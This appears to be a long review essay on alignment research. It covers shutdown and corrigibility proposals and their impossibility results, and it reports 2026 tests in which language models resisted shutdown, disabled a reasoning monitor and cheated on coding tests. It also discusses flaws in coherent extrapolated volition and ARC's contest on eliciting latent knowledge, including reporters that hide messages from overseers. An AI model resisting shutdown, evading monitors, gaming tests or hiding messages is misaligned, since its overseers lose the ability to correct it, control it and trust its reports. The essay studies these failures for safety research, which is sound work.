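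The second and third fail too, in a less obvious way. The agent gets the score it would expect given that nobody presses the button, so it behaves as if nobody will. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches the coin, its expected score is 5. If it first builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays up only when the coin lands heads, so the formula values this plan at 10. The agent therefore has an incentive to shut itself down after bad news and to remove anything that would press the button after good news. Soares and colleagues point out that this could include the programmers.

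"Corrigibility" concluded that no known utility function met all five of its requirements. Armstrong's later version of utility indifference avoided the problem with successor agents, but its agent still acted as if it had false beliefs and took bad gambles.

### The same failure in new designs

Arbital describes three further attempts. One gives the two goals fixed weights, such as 75% and 25%, whatever the real chance of a press. The agent then can't gain by changing that chance, but it can gain by linking the button to another event. For example, if an asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button only if it hits. The agent then calculates just a 25% chance of impact. It could raise its calculated chance of winning a lottery in the same way.

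Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor considered having the agent use the true chance of a press and choose an action that is still best after accounting for how that action changes the chance. In the asteroid case there may be no such action, because each choice changes the chance enough to make a different one look better. They then removed the link between the button and its causes from the agent's calculations, so that tying the button to the asteroid would achieve nothing. Arbital suggests that this agent might treat the real world as nearly impossible, because the button does have causes there.

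The problem with successors also returned. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examined agents that try to serve a person's goals while still learning what those goals are, a design called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A simple form of indifference kept such an agent from avoiding its button if avoiding it had a slight downside. But if the agent could gain even slightly by using the button's parts for something else, it would get rid of the button.

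One result from this period has survived. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning, a standard learning method, doesn't teach an agent to avoid interruptions, because the agent always evaluates its situation as if it will take the best next step. They assumed that the agent can't modify itself, so their result doesn't cover the requirement about successors.

### Holtman's repair

Koen Holtman believes the indifference method works and the 2015 attempt misapplied it. In his view, Soares and colleagues used a conditional probability where they needed a counterfactual. Given that the button stayed up, the coin must have landed heads. But if someone had disconnected the button, the coin would still have been as likely to land tails, so building the arm gains nothing. Soares and colleagues had themselves suggested that counterfactual reasoning might solve this part of the problem.

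Holtman's *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) constructs a safety layer that lets people keep correcting an agent's goal. Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) objects that this layer has much the same limitation as Orseau and Armstrong's work, which needs a description of the world that leaves out the agent or its shutdown signals. An agent that knows it exists can think about changing itself. Holtman's earlier *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) warns that an agent that learns its goal from people's corrections has an incentive to manipulate them into corrections that remove obstacles to a higher score.

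### A proof that something has to give

*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* explains why indifference kept producing bad gambles. The proof uses two reasonable-sounding conditions. The first, about bets, is that if two actions make a button press equally likely, the agent should prefer the one with the higher expected score. The second, about indifference, is that if one action scores higher whether or not the button is pressed, the agent should prefer it, regardless of how it affects the chance of a press.

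The original example involves two countries at war, but a button works equally well. The agent can make a press likely (90%) or unlikely (10%), and it can bet on either outcome. A winning bet pays 1, and betting on the more likely outcome costs 0.1.

| Action | Score if no press | Score if press | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: make a press likely, bet against it | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| B: make a press likely, bet on it | −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
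| C: make a press unlikely, bet on it | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| D: make a press unlikely, bet against it | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.8 |

The condition about bets makes the agent prefer B to A and D to C. But C beats B in both middle columns, and A beats D in both, so the condition about indifference makes it prefer C to B and A to D. It therefore prefers A to D, D to C, C to B and B to A. These preferences are circular, so any agent without circular preferences must violate one of the conditions.

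The 2015 agent violates the requirement about bets. It would accept a bet that creates one paperclip if nobody presses the shutdown button and destroys a million paperclips if somebody does, even when somebody is nearly certain to press it.

The proof doesn't show that the shutdown problem is unsolvable, because a good solution might break one of the conditions harmlessly. Breaking one may even be desirable. A commenter imagined an AI tasked with raising human intelligence. It could run careful studies, or release a virus that raises intelligence faster and also makes people love the AI too much to switch it off. Neither plan is likely to lead to anyone pressing the shutdown button, so the condition about bets favours the virus.

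### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems that cover a wider class of agents than the 2015 results. The first is that, under six conditions, an agent will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome with one.

The second suggests that useful agents will usually have such a preference. Suppose an agent can discover between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer among runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and two in a long run, it must prefer four facts in a short run to two in a long one. So each long run can tie with at most one short run. Of the 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run, the agent has a preference in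 at least 30, and in each of those it has a reason to influence when it shuts down.

By the third theorem, an agent that will give up something now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also give up something now to control the button later. More patient agents will give up more for that control.

Thornley intended the conditions as a guide, since a shutdownable agent has to break at least one of them. Breaking some of them would leave an agent hardly useful, because it couldn't think one step ahead or act sensibly under uncertainty. Developers could train an agent to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley doubts they could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough. Thornley chose to explore completeness, which requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. If one option improves slightly, an agent that was exactly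 indifferent will choose it, but an agent with a gap in its preferences may still have no preference.

The resulting proposal is called POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A POST agent would still prefer five facts to four in runs of equal length, but it would have no preference in any of the 36 pairs of one short and one long run. Cullen and colleagues trained agents in simple grid worlds to choose at random between run lengths and to do well within each, and the agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

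Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that this safety requires the agent to give up too much. In one grid world, the agent has two moves, but pressing a button gives it three more, which let it collect more coins. An ordinary agent presses the button, while a POST agent chooses at random between the short run and the long one. It does this however many coins the longer run offers, so its potential loss is unlimited. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. Hudson adds that POST doesn't ensure corrigibility, because the agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty.

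### Ranked goals

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) begins with another impossibility result. In a certain class of environments, no agent that maximizes a single reward can meet all five requirements. In these environments, shutdown gives no reward, some catastrophes give a positive reward, and the agent can rewire its reward to get more than twice what any honest action could give. These rewards give the agent a strong incentive to tamper, so the result is narrower than it might seem. It doesn't cover designs that compensate the agent for shutdown, as Armstrong's did.

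Nayebi's solution uses five scores, weighted in order of importance: deferring to people, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a violation of the safety goals. Nayebi proves that the agent meets the requirements exactly in a single round. Over many rounds, the chance of a violation stays below a limit that depends on how accurately the agent has learned the scores. The scores are still added into one total, so the protection comes from what each score rewards and how much weight it has.

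The proposal makes the agent less useful, because it must ask for approval before every action, and acting without approval counts as a failure. The guarantee for many rounds also requires a very impatient agent. One of its conditions is that a safety margin smaller than the fourth weight must exceed 2*B*γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the value of a reward one round later relative to the same reward now, and *B* is more than four times the fourth weight. This is possible only if γ is below 1/9. Agents that plan ahead need a γ much closer to 1.

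Nayebi handles successors by requiring every new agent to inherit the same five scores. But an attacker could overwrite the scores, and Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave. The proof uses an agent that does something catastrophic only if a given computer program eventually stops, which no method can predict for every program. An efficient procedure can still check whether an agent misbehaves within a fixed number of steps.

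### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson's proposal, first released in October 2025, starts by giving the agent something that earlier designers had tried to withhold: the ability to refuse shutdown at no cost. An agent that can simply refuse has no reason to spend effort on jamming the button or deceiving anyone. Hudson then rewards each action according to how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused, plus a small bonus δ for accepting:

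reward(*a*, accept) = value(*a*, refuse) + δ

Suppose a robot can walk straight to its target or first make a detour to disable the signal that carries shutdown requests. Walking straight there and refusing any request is worth 10, and making the detour is worth 9. If accepting requests earns a bonus of 0.1, walking straight there and accepting them is worth 10.1, more than any alternative. The robot chooses each action only for its immediate reward, but it can still plan because that reward is a forecast of long-term success.

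Hudson proves that this works for any goal that doesn't include its own survival as an end in itself, and that it doesn't reduce performance before a request arrives. The proof assumes that outcomes depend on what the agent does and not on which goal it has. The coin-and-arm trick also fails, because the forecast is made as if the agent refuses a request, and the coin still lands tails. But Hudson shows that the agent acts as the original agent would if its goal were sure to survive every official update. The agent should therefore still accept terrible odds on a bet that it won't be shut down.

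In one experiment, three language models had to pass coding tests that could be passed only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When the researchers told the models they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt described the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time. They still cheated about 92% of the time, as the theory predicts, because the transformation leaves the original goal intact.

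Hudson acknowledges several limits. An agent that can prevent shutdown without giving anything up has no reason not to, and it may also prevent shutdown by accident. It can also cause damage before anyone asks it to stop. To discourage the agent from creating incorrigible successors, Hudson assumes a known list of actions that create them and penalizes those actions. Writing such a list for a real system could bring back the problem of listing every forbidden act. Building a system that can refuse shutdown and relying on a small learned bonus to keep it from refusing is also risky in practice.

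### Has the problem been framed too strictly?

Thorstad thinks much of this work addresses a harder problem than the one that matters for human survival, which only requires an agent to accept shutdown when continuing to run would lead to an existential catastrophe. Thorstad also drops the rule against an agent causing its own shutdown, since it might be good for a dangerous agent to encourage people to stop it.

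On this view, Thornley's first theorem leaves out the information an agent gets from a shutdown request. An urgent request is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes would care whether it was defying them. Such an agent might sometimes go against what people want but still be unwilling to cause a catastrophe after an explicit warning. Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, according to which trained agents will often avoid shutdown in new situations. The theorem assumes that training makes every goal consistent with past behaviour equally likely, whereas real models apply what they learned in familiar cases to new ones.

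These are good reasons not to treat the theorems as evidence that catastrophe is likely. The reasons are less helpful to a developer who wants a guarantee, because they depend on the agent already caring about the right things. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that is told to maximize people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what provides it. It would willingly learn whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, but would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. An agent that accepts shutdown only when its users want to shut it down also has an incentive to influence what they want.

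### What the sequence achieved

Even the simplest design made the agent obey once somebody pressed the button. Since 2015 designers have also known how to remove the agent's incentive to spend resources on controlling the button. The gambles that came with indifference were harder to remove. Counterfactual reasoning handles the arm and coin cases, but the agent still plans as though shutdown won't happen.

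Of the five requirements, the one about successors has the worst record and looks the hardest to patch. Armstrong's first proposal, the 2015 version and the design examined in 2017 all failed to meet it. Nayebi and Hudson meet it largely by assuming either scores that every new agent inherits or a list of dangerous actions that somebody else must supply.

The impossibility results narrowed the search. Soares and colleagues suspected that researchers might have to give up ordinary utility maximization, and later proofs identified which parts. Thornley dropped completeness. Hudson proved that an agent with enough options can be fully interruptible only if its goal doesn't depend on the consequences of its actions, and designed the transformation to meet that condition. Researchers now disagree more about how much usefulness to give up, and whether training can produce the agent that the formula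 describes, than about whether a formula exists. The proposals have converged somewhat, although none meets all five requirements without an assumption that a real system might violate.

### Shutdown tests in 2026

Current language models don't follow any of these formulas, so researchers have to test how they behave. Thorstad summarizes a study by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who warned 13 models partway through a set of math problems that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88–95% of trials. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 2% or less in o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, telling three leading models exactly how to comply eliminated the resistance, which suggests that confusion caused some of it.

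*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents at work and ran 63,000 tests on seven models. When the models could use a digital signature to confirm who sent the request, they failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the type of task. Some confirmed the sender and still refused, so that they could finish their work. Other tests removed the signature check or hid fake requests in files that the models read. The table gives results for four of the models on tasks in a computer terminal.

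| Model | Ignored real requests, with signature check | Ignored real requests, without check | Stopped for fake requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

When models couldn't check who had sent a shutdown request, the ones that obeyed real requests most reliably also tended to be the easiest for an impostor to stop. The five requirements don't cover this problem because they assume that only the right people can reach the button.

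The tests measure only whether a model stops when told to, which was the easiest requirement to meet in the theoretical work. As Biyani and colleagues point out, an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would get a perfect score.

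## Proposals to serve everyone's idealized wishes

A working shutdown button would let people stop an AI, but somebody would still have to decide what the AI should aim at. That question is harder to settle, because no experiment can show which aim is right. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very advanced AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.

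In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who knew this wouldn't simply hand over box A. Fred's *volition* is what he would choose if he knew the facts, and *extrapolating* it means working out that choice. Extrapolation can also change what Fred wants for other people. If he wants to kill a man out of hatred but hopes to become someone who hates nobody, his volition doesn't include the killing.

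The AI would act only where extrapolated wishes were *coherent*, meaning that they largely agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account by Yudkowsky, supposes that nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips but would disagree about pizza toppings. The AI would then prevent people from being turned into paperclips, but wouldn't interfere with their choice of toppings. The majority wouldn't always prevail. In the 2004 version, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also wanted it to be easier to block an action than to cause one.

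These principles did not include a rule for combining the wishes of people who still disagreed after all that thought. Such people might also disagree about which rule to use.

### Delegates who bargain

The repair came from moral philosophy. For a person who doesn't know which moral theory is correct, Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, imagined a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the probability the person gives it. The delegates bargain and then vote. Someone who gave selfishness a 90% chance of being right and utilitarianism 10% would live mostly for themselves, but might donate some income to a cause that the utilitarian delegates thought especially important.

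Under ordinary voting, the delegates for one theory could ignore the rest if they made up 51% of the total. Bostrom therefore has the delegates believe that a lottery will decide, in which an option with 10% of the votes has a 10% chance of winning. They also expect that if they can't agree on a deal, there will be a lottery among everyone's favourite options. In fact the option with the most votes always wins, but the delegates don't know that.

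Newberry and Ord (2021) gave the first formal account of the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They saw an advantage in the fact that even a large majority would have to bargain with small minorities to keep options the majority dreaded out of the lottery.

By then Arbital had adopted the parliament for coherent extrapolated volition, with delegates representing people instead of moral theories. This seemed to protect minorities. For example, a few people who cared strongly about animals could prevent cruelty that would benefit most others only a little.

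### An advantage for people who want harm

Thomas Cederborg (2023) pointed out in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* that the lottery also gives extra power to anyone who sincerely wants other people to suffer. In a three-person example, Ana and Ben want good lives for everyone, while Cal thinks they are heretics who deserve punishment. Each has a delegate with one vote, and they score three possible outcomes as follows.

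| Outcome | Ana | Ben | Cal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good lives for everyone | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Severe punishment of Ana and Ben | −100 | −100 | 10 |
| Milder punishment of Ana and Ben | −20 | −20 | 4 |

If the delegates don't make a deal, they expect a two-thirds chance of good lives and a one-third chance of severe punishment. To Ana and Ben, that lottery is worth ⅔ × 10 + ⅓ × (−100), or about −26.7. To Cal, it is worth ⅓ × 10, or about 3.3. All three prefer the milder punishment, so their delegates vote for it unanimously and the AI carries it out.

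Without a deal, good lives would have won by two votes to one. The delegates for Ana and Ben gave way because they feared a lottery that they had been falsely led to expect.

Cal's advantage depends on how much harm Cal wants to do. If Cal's favourite outcome scored only −10 for the other two, the lottery would be worth 3.3 to them, and they would refuse the milder punishment. Cederborg also describes a person who wants everyone else punished but will settle for something harmless, such as a larger say over distant galaxies, and the others will concede more of it the more hateful this person is.

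Very small groups can have the same advantage. In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky supposes that 1% of people would prefer to create Hell for everyone else, and that Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the other 99%, slightly worse than nothing. They would give up the whole future to avoid it. More generally, if Hell is *h* times as bad as Heaven is good, a hostile group can demand everything once its share of the population, *p*, is large enough:

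*p* > 1/(1 + *h*)

Yudkowsky agreed that this was more than enough reason not to start the bargaining from such a lottery. He added that anyone who could miss the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to carry out the proposal. The note doesn't include a different starting point.

The 2004 version was meant to let strong objections block an action, so Ana and Ben's objections should block both punishments. The bargaining version removed that protection and treated their objections as a reason to make concessions.

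### Other ways to combine wishes

Cederborg suggested his own repair, in which the AI would ignore any wish about a person unless the wish showed concern for that person's well-being or the person approved of the AI considering it. Cal's wish to punish Ana and Ben would then have no influence, so their delegates would have no reason to fear it. Somebody would still have to define terms such as "concern" and decide, for example, whether an inquisitor shows concern for a heretic by wishing to punish him in the sincere belief that this saves his soul.

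In January 2025, Cederborg's *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argued that several other repairs also fail. The simplest is to remove the lottery, but then a 51% majority that agrees about everything can do whatever it likes to the other 49%, even if its members barely care about the matter. With a sufficiently powerful AI on its side, the majority wouldn't have to consider the risk of civil war, as it would in ordinary politics.

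Another repair keeps the lottery but allows only outcomes that leave nobody worse off. This works for Ana, Ben and Cal, because Cal loses nothing when everyone has a good life. But if Cal thought an AI that spares heretics was worse than no AI at all, the rule would exclude that outcome too. Cederborg argues that among billions of people, anything the AI did would make somebody worse off, and so would doing nothing, so the delegates would have no options left. Designers could decide that some losses don't count, such as Cal's disappointment at how other people live, but that comes close to Cederborg's own rule.

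In a third approach, which involves no bargaining, the AI assigns each person a utility function, rescales these functions so that everyone has an equal say, and chooses the outcome with the highest total utility. One way to rescale them is to give them all the same variance, a measure of how widely each function's values are spread. According to Newberry and Ord, a 2020 study of such methods for moral uncertainty found this one the most promising.

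Cederborg tests it on Bob, who wants exactly one outcome and considers all others equally worthless. Suppose there are *n* outcomes, and Bob scores his favourite 1 and the rest 0. His scores have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 1/√*n*, so rescaling them to a standard deviation of 1 widens the gap between his favourite and everything else to about √*n*. For someone who scores half the outcomes 1 and the other half 0, the gap becomes only 2. With a million outcomes, Bob's gap is 1,000, so he can outweigh almost 500 people who put his favourite in their bad half.

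To outweigh eight billion such people, Bob needs about 3 × 10²⁰ possible outcomes. An AI that could choose any design for its successor would have far more. Cederborg mentions designs that give each person's delegate anywhere from zero to 10²⁰ votes, and every combination is a separate option. Bob would therefore get whatever he wanted. Two related methods of rescaling have the same flaw. The method rewards people for being single-minded, even if perhaps nobody is quite as single-minded as Bob.

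So three of the repairs give power to a hateful minority, a bare majority or a fixated individual, and the fourth leaves the AI nothing it may do. We would expect this pattern if the problem resists patching. Cederborg thinks the common cause is that the AI adopts wishes about each person while giving that person almost no say in which ones. He argues that any AI that does what a group wants will have this flaw. For example, a man might like cracking his knuckles while everyone else would prefer him not to enjoy it, and they might disagree about nothing else. An AI that serves the group will change him, while an AI that gives him a say in which wishes about him it adopts will leave him alone.

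The example shows convincingly that the two aims can conflict. Cederborg goes further and says that an ordinary person has no reason to expect help rather than harm from any AI that serves a group. That doesn't follow from his cases, which show only that several plausible methods are dangerous. People's wishes about strangers aren't random, and a method that gave no bonus to hatred or fixation might produce good results if most people wish each other well.

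### Replies and later repairs

Few people have replied, and mostly in comments. Much depends on whether anyone would still want to torture others after learning more and thinking longer. One commenter on *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* guessed that nobody would, because people who favour eternal torture are confused. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that even someone with a minuscule concern about suffering would avoid causing it as a side effect. But it says the strongest counterargument is that some people would use their resources to torture their enemies for ever.

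Cederborg replies that reflection could make some people worse. He imagines an animal rights campaigner who assumes everyone would agree with him if they knew the facts. When the campaigner learns that well-informed people still choose to eat meat, he decides they are wicked and deserve punishment. Nobody can yet extrapolate a real person's wishes, so we cannot find out how common such people are.

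The same commenter thought that true fanatics are too rare to matter. Whether that's right depends on *h* in the formula above. If Hell is a million times as bad as Heaven is good, about one fanatic in a million is enough to matter. The commenter also suggested that minds designed for well-being might be capable of as much happiness as suffering, in which case *h* would be about 1 and a hostile group would have to make up about half the population to matter.

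Designers could also exclude fanatics. The commenter warned that excluding people usually makes it harder for everyone else to agree on a proposal, but thought fanatics were unpopular enough for this to work. Arbital already included a similar safeguard. The AI would first work out what the project's contributors would want on reflection, and let them accept or reject the plan it had made for everyone. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without those who, given unchecked power, wouldn't care about anyone else's welfare.

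The second attempt would leave Cal out. But the AI would also need a rule for combining the contributors' wishes, and if their delegates bargained under the same lottery, one hateful contributor could gain the same advantage. Cederborg objects to safeguards of this kind more generally, because they may fail, and a project with a bad aim is dangerous if they do.

A commenter on *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* doubted that any of these proposals would guide the first very capable AIs, and thought those AIs were more likely to follow their developers' instructions. Cederborg answered that Yudkowsky's plan always began with a more limited AI, and that people who had one might later use it to build an AI that acts for everyone.

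There have been few later repairs. A 2024 proposal called ELYSIUM would give people separate, individualized utopias, which might leave them less to bargain over. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad recommend a parliamentary approach to alignment and suggest ways to test it. None of these discussions has produced a version of the parliament that its critics accept.

### Seven years without an objection

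Cederborg dates the bargaining version to 2016, so seven years passed before he published this objection. The voting rule had been public for 14 years by then. There is no count of how many people examined either, though Bostrom's original post drew 71 comments. Later, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* invited readers of an online forum to work out the details together. One participant reported that two workshops had studied such models and had failed to solve a different problem, in which most of the delegates might agree to build a new AI that left the others out.

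Probably dozens of people had thought about the voting rule, and some came close to finding its flaw. Bostrom said the delegates shouldn't use blackmail, though he had no full definition of it. But Cal isn't blackmailing anyone, because Cal really wants the punishment. Newberry and Ord also discussed objections, chiefly that the parliament could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Nearly all of this work concerned a single person's moral theories, as does more recent research such as *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024). Cederborg points out that one moral theory hardly ever demands that another suffer, so in that setting the flaw was harmless and easy to overlook. But among billions of people, some will want others to suffer. The years philosophers spent on the original version were therefore a poor test of the new one. In the comments on his 2023 essay, Cederborg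 wrote that no serious research project was dedicated to checking proposals of this kind.

A proposal's survival is stronger evidence when more people have tried to break it. Suppose each careful reader has a 5% chance of noticing a flaw. Ten readers working independently would all miss it 60% of the time, but 100 readers would all miss it only 0.6% of the time. The proposal could survive for seven years in either case, so its age has to be adjusted for how much people searched for flaws. Real readers also share assumptions, so 100 of them may find no more than far fewer independent readers would. Some ciphers have been broken even after surviving years of attacks by experts.

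Cederborg's objection took only a few lines of arithmetic, yet the flaw lasted seven years, most likely because hardly anyone was looking. An optimist can point out that he found it before anyone tried to build such an AI, and that Yudkowsky accepted the objection the same year. Cederborg thinks that publishing the flaw has removed most of the danger from that version of the proposal.

Pessimists can cite an Arbital footnote on defining coherent extrapolated volition. If developers need many attempts, the one that finally passes probably still has flaws, all of them hidden. Cederborg's own rule may have hidden flaws too, so another seven years without anyone finding a serious fault in it will be weak evidence that it is sound unless many more people have looked for one.

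## The contest to make an AI report what it knows

Hardly anyone had looked for flaws in the parliament. In early 2022, by contrast, ARC described a single problem in detail, offered cash for proposed solutions, and tried to break the submissions.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK) is the problem of training an AI to report what it knows, including facts that people can't check. Christiano and colleagues explain it with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI contains a *predictor*, which predicts what the vault's camera would show if the AI carried out a given series of actions. The AI considers many such plans and chooses one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for anyone to follow. The best-looking video might come from a plan in which somebody hacks the camera and the diamond disappears. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has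 to represent the hacking somewhere in its calculations, even though the video doesn't show it.

ARC first proposed adding a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" Developers would train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer and hope that it also answered hard questions honestly. But two different kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's information about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* answers with what it predicts a person would believe after watching the video.

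Suppose the training includes 1,000 simple cases. If people label them all correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers, so training doesn't favour the translator, which is the honest reporter. If people mislabel five cases, the simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the translator matches only 995, so training favours the simulator. After a theft that people can't see, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it's safe.

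### Rounds before the contest

ARC had already tried to solve the problem with better data. In one version, a person secretly plans the tampering and then labels the video, since the planner knows what happened. This breaks if the reporter instead simulates a very thorough person who checks for every trick a human could have planned. ARC then supposed that AI assistants could teach people new science, so that the labels covered more cases. But training might still be a more efficient way to find useful facts about the world than any process people can follow.

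ARC turned to penalties based on how the reporter works. One proposal penalized reporters that wait for the end of the predictor's calculations, because a human simulator needs the finished video, whereas a translator needs only the moment of the theft. Christiano and colleagues countered with a robber who first rigs the camera to always show the diamond, and who steals only if nobody will ever notice. The predictor can then establish that people will believe the diamond is safe before it works out whether the theft happens. A reporter could therefore save time by answering "safe" whenever the diamond is safe or people are bound to think so.

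ARC found these rounds encouraging. The researchers had first thought the core difficulty was finding any training objective that favored the translator, but several of their ideas achieved this in the simplest case. They were no longer sure that the problem was fundamentally difficult rather than a series of technical difficulties. In December 2021 Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

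### What a prize meant

*Prizes for ELK proposals*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. A proposal could win if it survived every break ARC had listed so far, forcing ARC to think of a new one. If several people submitted a similar idea, ARC could publish a break for it, and later entries had to survive that break too. The top prize was for ideas that ARC hadn't considered and that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break.

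The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, and nobody won $50,000. A prize meant a proposal had survived a particular list of breaks, not that it was sound. It didn't always mean the idea was new either, because ARC also wanted to reward people for understanding the problem.

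### Reporters that help another AI

A video can look the same whether the diamond is safe or somebody has hacked the camera. A human simulator gives the same answers in both cases, while a translator's answers differ, so some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. ARC had already listed a reporter that defeats this proposal. It uses the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to pick any story that fits the video, so its answers vary regardless of what is true.

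The most popular repair was to reward useful variation. A second AI uses the reporter's answers for some task, such as guessing the numbers inside the predictor, and the reporter gets a higher reward when its answers help. Answers chosen at random should help much less, at least if the second AI has limited computing power.

The first break is that the two AIs can learn a code. The reporter can send messages by varying its wording without changing the meaning, or by choosing its answers arbitrarily when people don't know the truth. With 20 yes-or-no questions that people can't answer, it could send any of about a million messages (2²⁰). The Alignment Research Center thought channels like these were essentially always available, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals with this flaw.

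Other entrants closed the channels by removing variations in wording or asking questions with few possible answers. They also required the answers to be consistent with one another, so the reporter couldn't make up each one separately. In the second break, the reporter hides the message in its choice of a whole consistent story. For example, it could say anything about the dark side of the moon without contradicting its answers about the vault. Designers can leave out irrelevant questions, but when tampering is possible, the video doesn't settle some relevant facts either, including whether anyone tampered. This break works only if the reporter can hide messages this way without too much computation. ARC called that a substantive extra assumption, and these proposals won prizes.

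### Reporters that change their answers gradually

Sam Marks, who won $20,000 in the first round, proposed a reporter whose answers change only a little when the world changes only a little. For example, in a series of robberies, a thief might raise a screen that shows a film of the diamond. Raising it takes one second in the first robbery, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. By the tenth, it takes about two thousandths of a second, and the camera misses it. A translator would give nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth robberies. A human simulator would report a theft in each of the first nine and then report that the diamond is safe in the tenth, and developers could penalize that jump.

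To do so, they need a measure of how much the world has changed. The simplest is how much the predictor's internal activity changes. But a predictor might store its information as something like sentences, where a small change to the text, such as adding the word "not", can greatly change the meaning. Correct answers would then change a lot even when the internal activity changed little, and the penalty could fall more heavily on the translator.

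A possible patch is to train the predictor to represent the world more smoothly, so that similar internal states lead to similar videos or develop in similar ways. The second break is that tiny differences in the world itself can quickly lead to very different outcomes. A slight change in a rolling ball's momentum, for example, might decide whether it clears a ridge or rolls back. ARC found no definition of continuity that reliably favoured the translator.

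In the first family, each patch made cheating harder and forced ARC to assume more. In the second, patching moved the difficulty from the reporter to the definition of a small change, as one would expect if the problem resists patching.

### The contest as data

The main families covered about 90% of the submissions. ARC listed the prizewinners by family, and the table counts each team once. One person appears in two families.

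| Idea | Winning entrants | How it might still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Make the reporter useful to another AI | 16 | It hides messages in its choice of story |
| Penalize reading too much of the predictor | 6 | Working out what people will believe can take less information than working out the truth |
| Train reporters for a series of stronger predictors | 3 | A new way of predicting appears suddenly |
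| Compress the predictor's information first | 2 | The compression itself simulates a human |
| Make answers change gradually | 1 | Correct answers can jump |
| Use the reporter to make changes inside the predictor | 1 | The reporter detects the change and plays along |

More than half of the listed winners had the same basic idea. ARC was pleased with the number and quality of the entries, and several contained tricks or breaks it hadn't seen before. But it had already considered most of the approaches, and it admitted that it had underestimated how similar the entries would be. So people were running out of new ideas even though the problem was still unsolved.

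Payments per entry also fell. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports $70,000 in prizes for 30 proposals submitted before 14 January, or about $2,300 each. If the final total includes that round, as it seems to, the other 167 proposals received an average of about $1,200. This is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because later entries had to survive more breaks and ARC says its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest.

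The entries may be similar because there are few good ways to build an honest reporter, but the entrants also weren't searching independently. They had read the same report, with its examples of penalties that fail, and ARC had told them which directions it thought promising. Repeated ideas can help to estimate how many remain undiscovered, but only among the ideas these entrants were likely to have. The contest therefore shows one approach becoming exhausted, but it is much weaker evidence about other approaches.

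An optimist can point out that ARC was running out of breaks too. To break the compression proposals, for example, ARC described a reporter that might need to list every possible world, and it wasn't sure any computer could do this efficiently enough. It conceded that compression seems to make a bad reporter's job harder.

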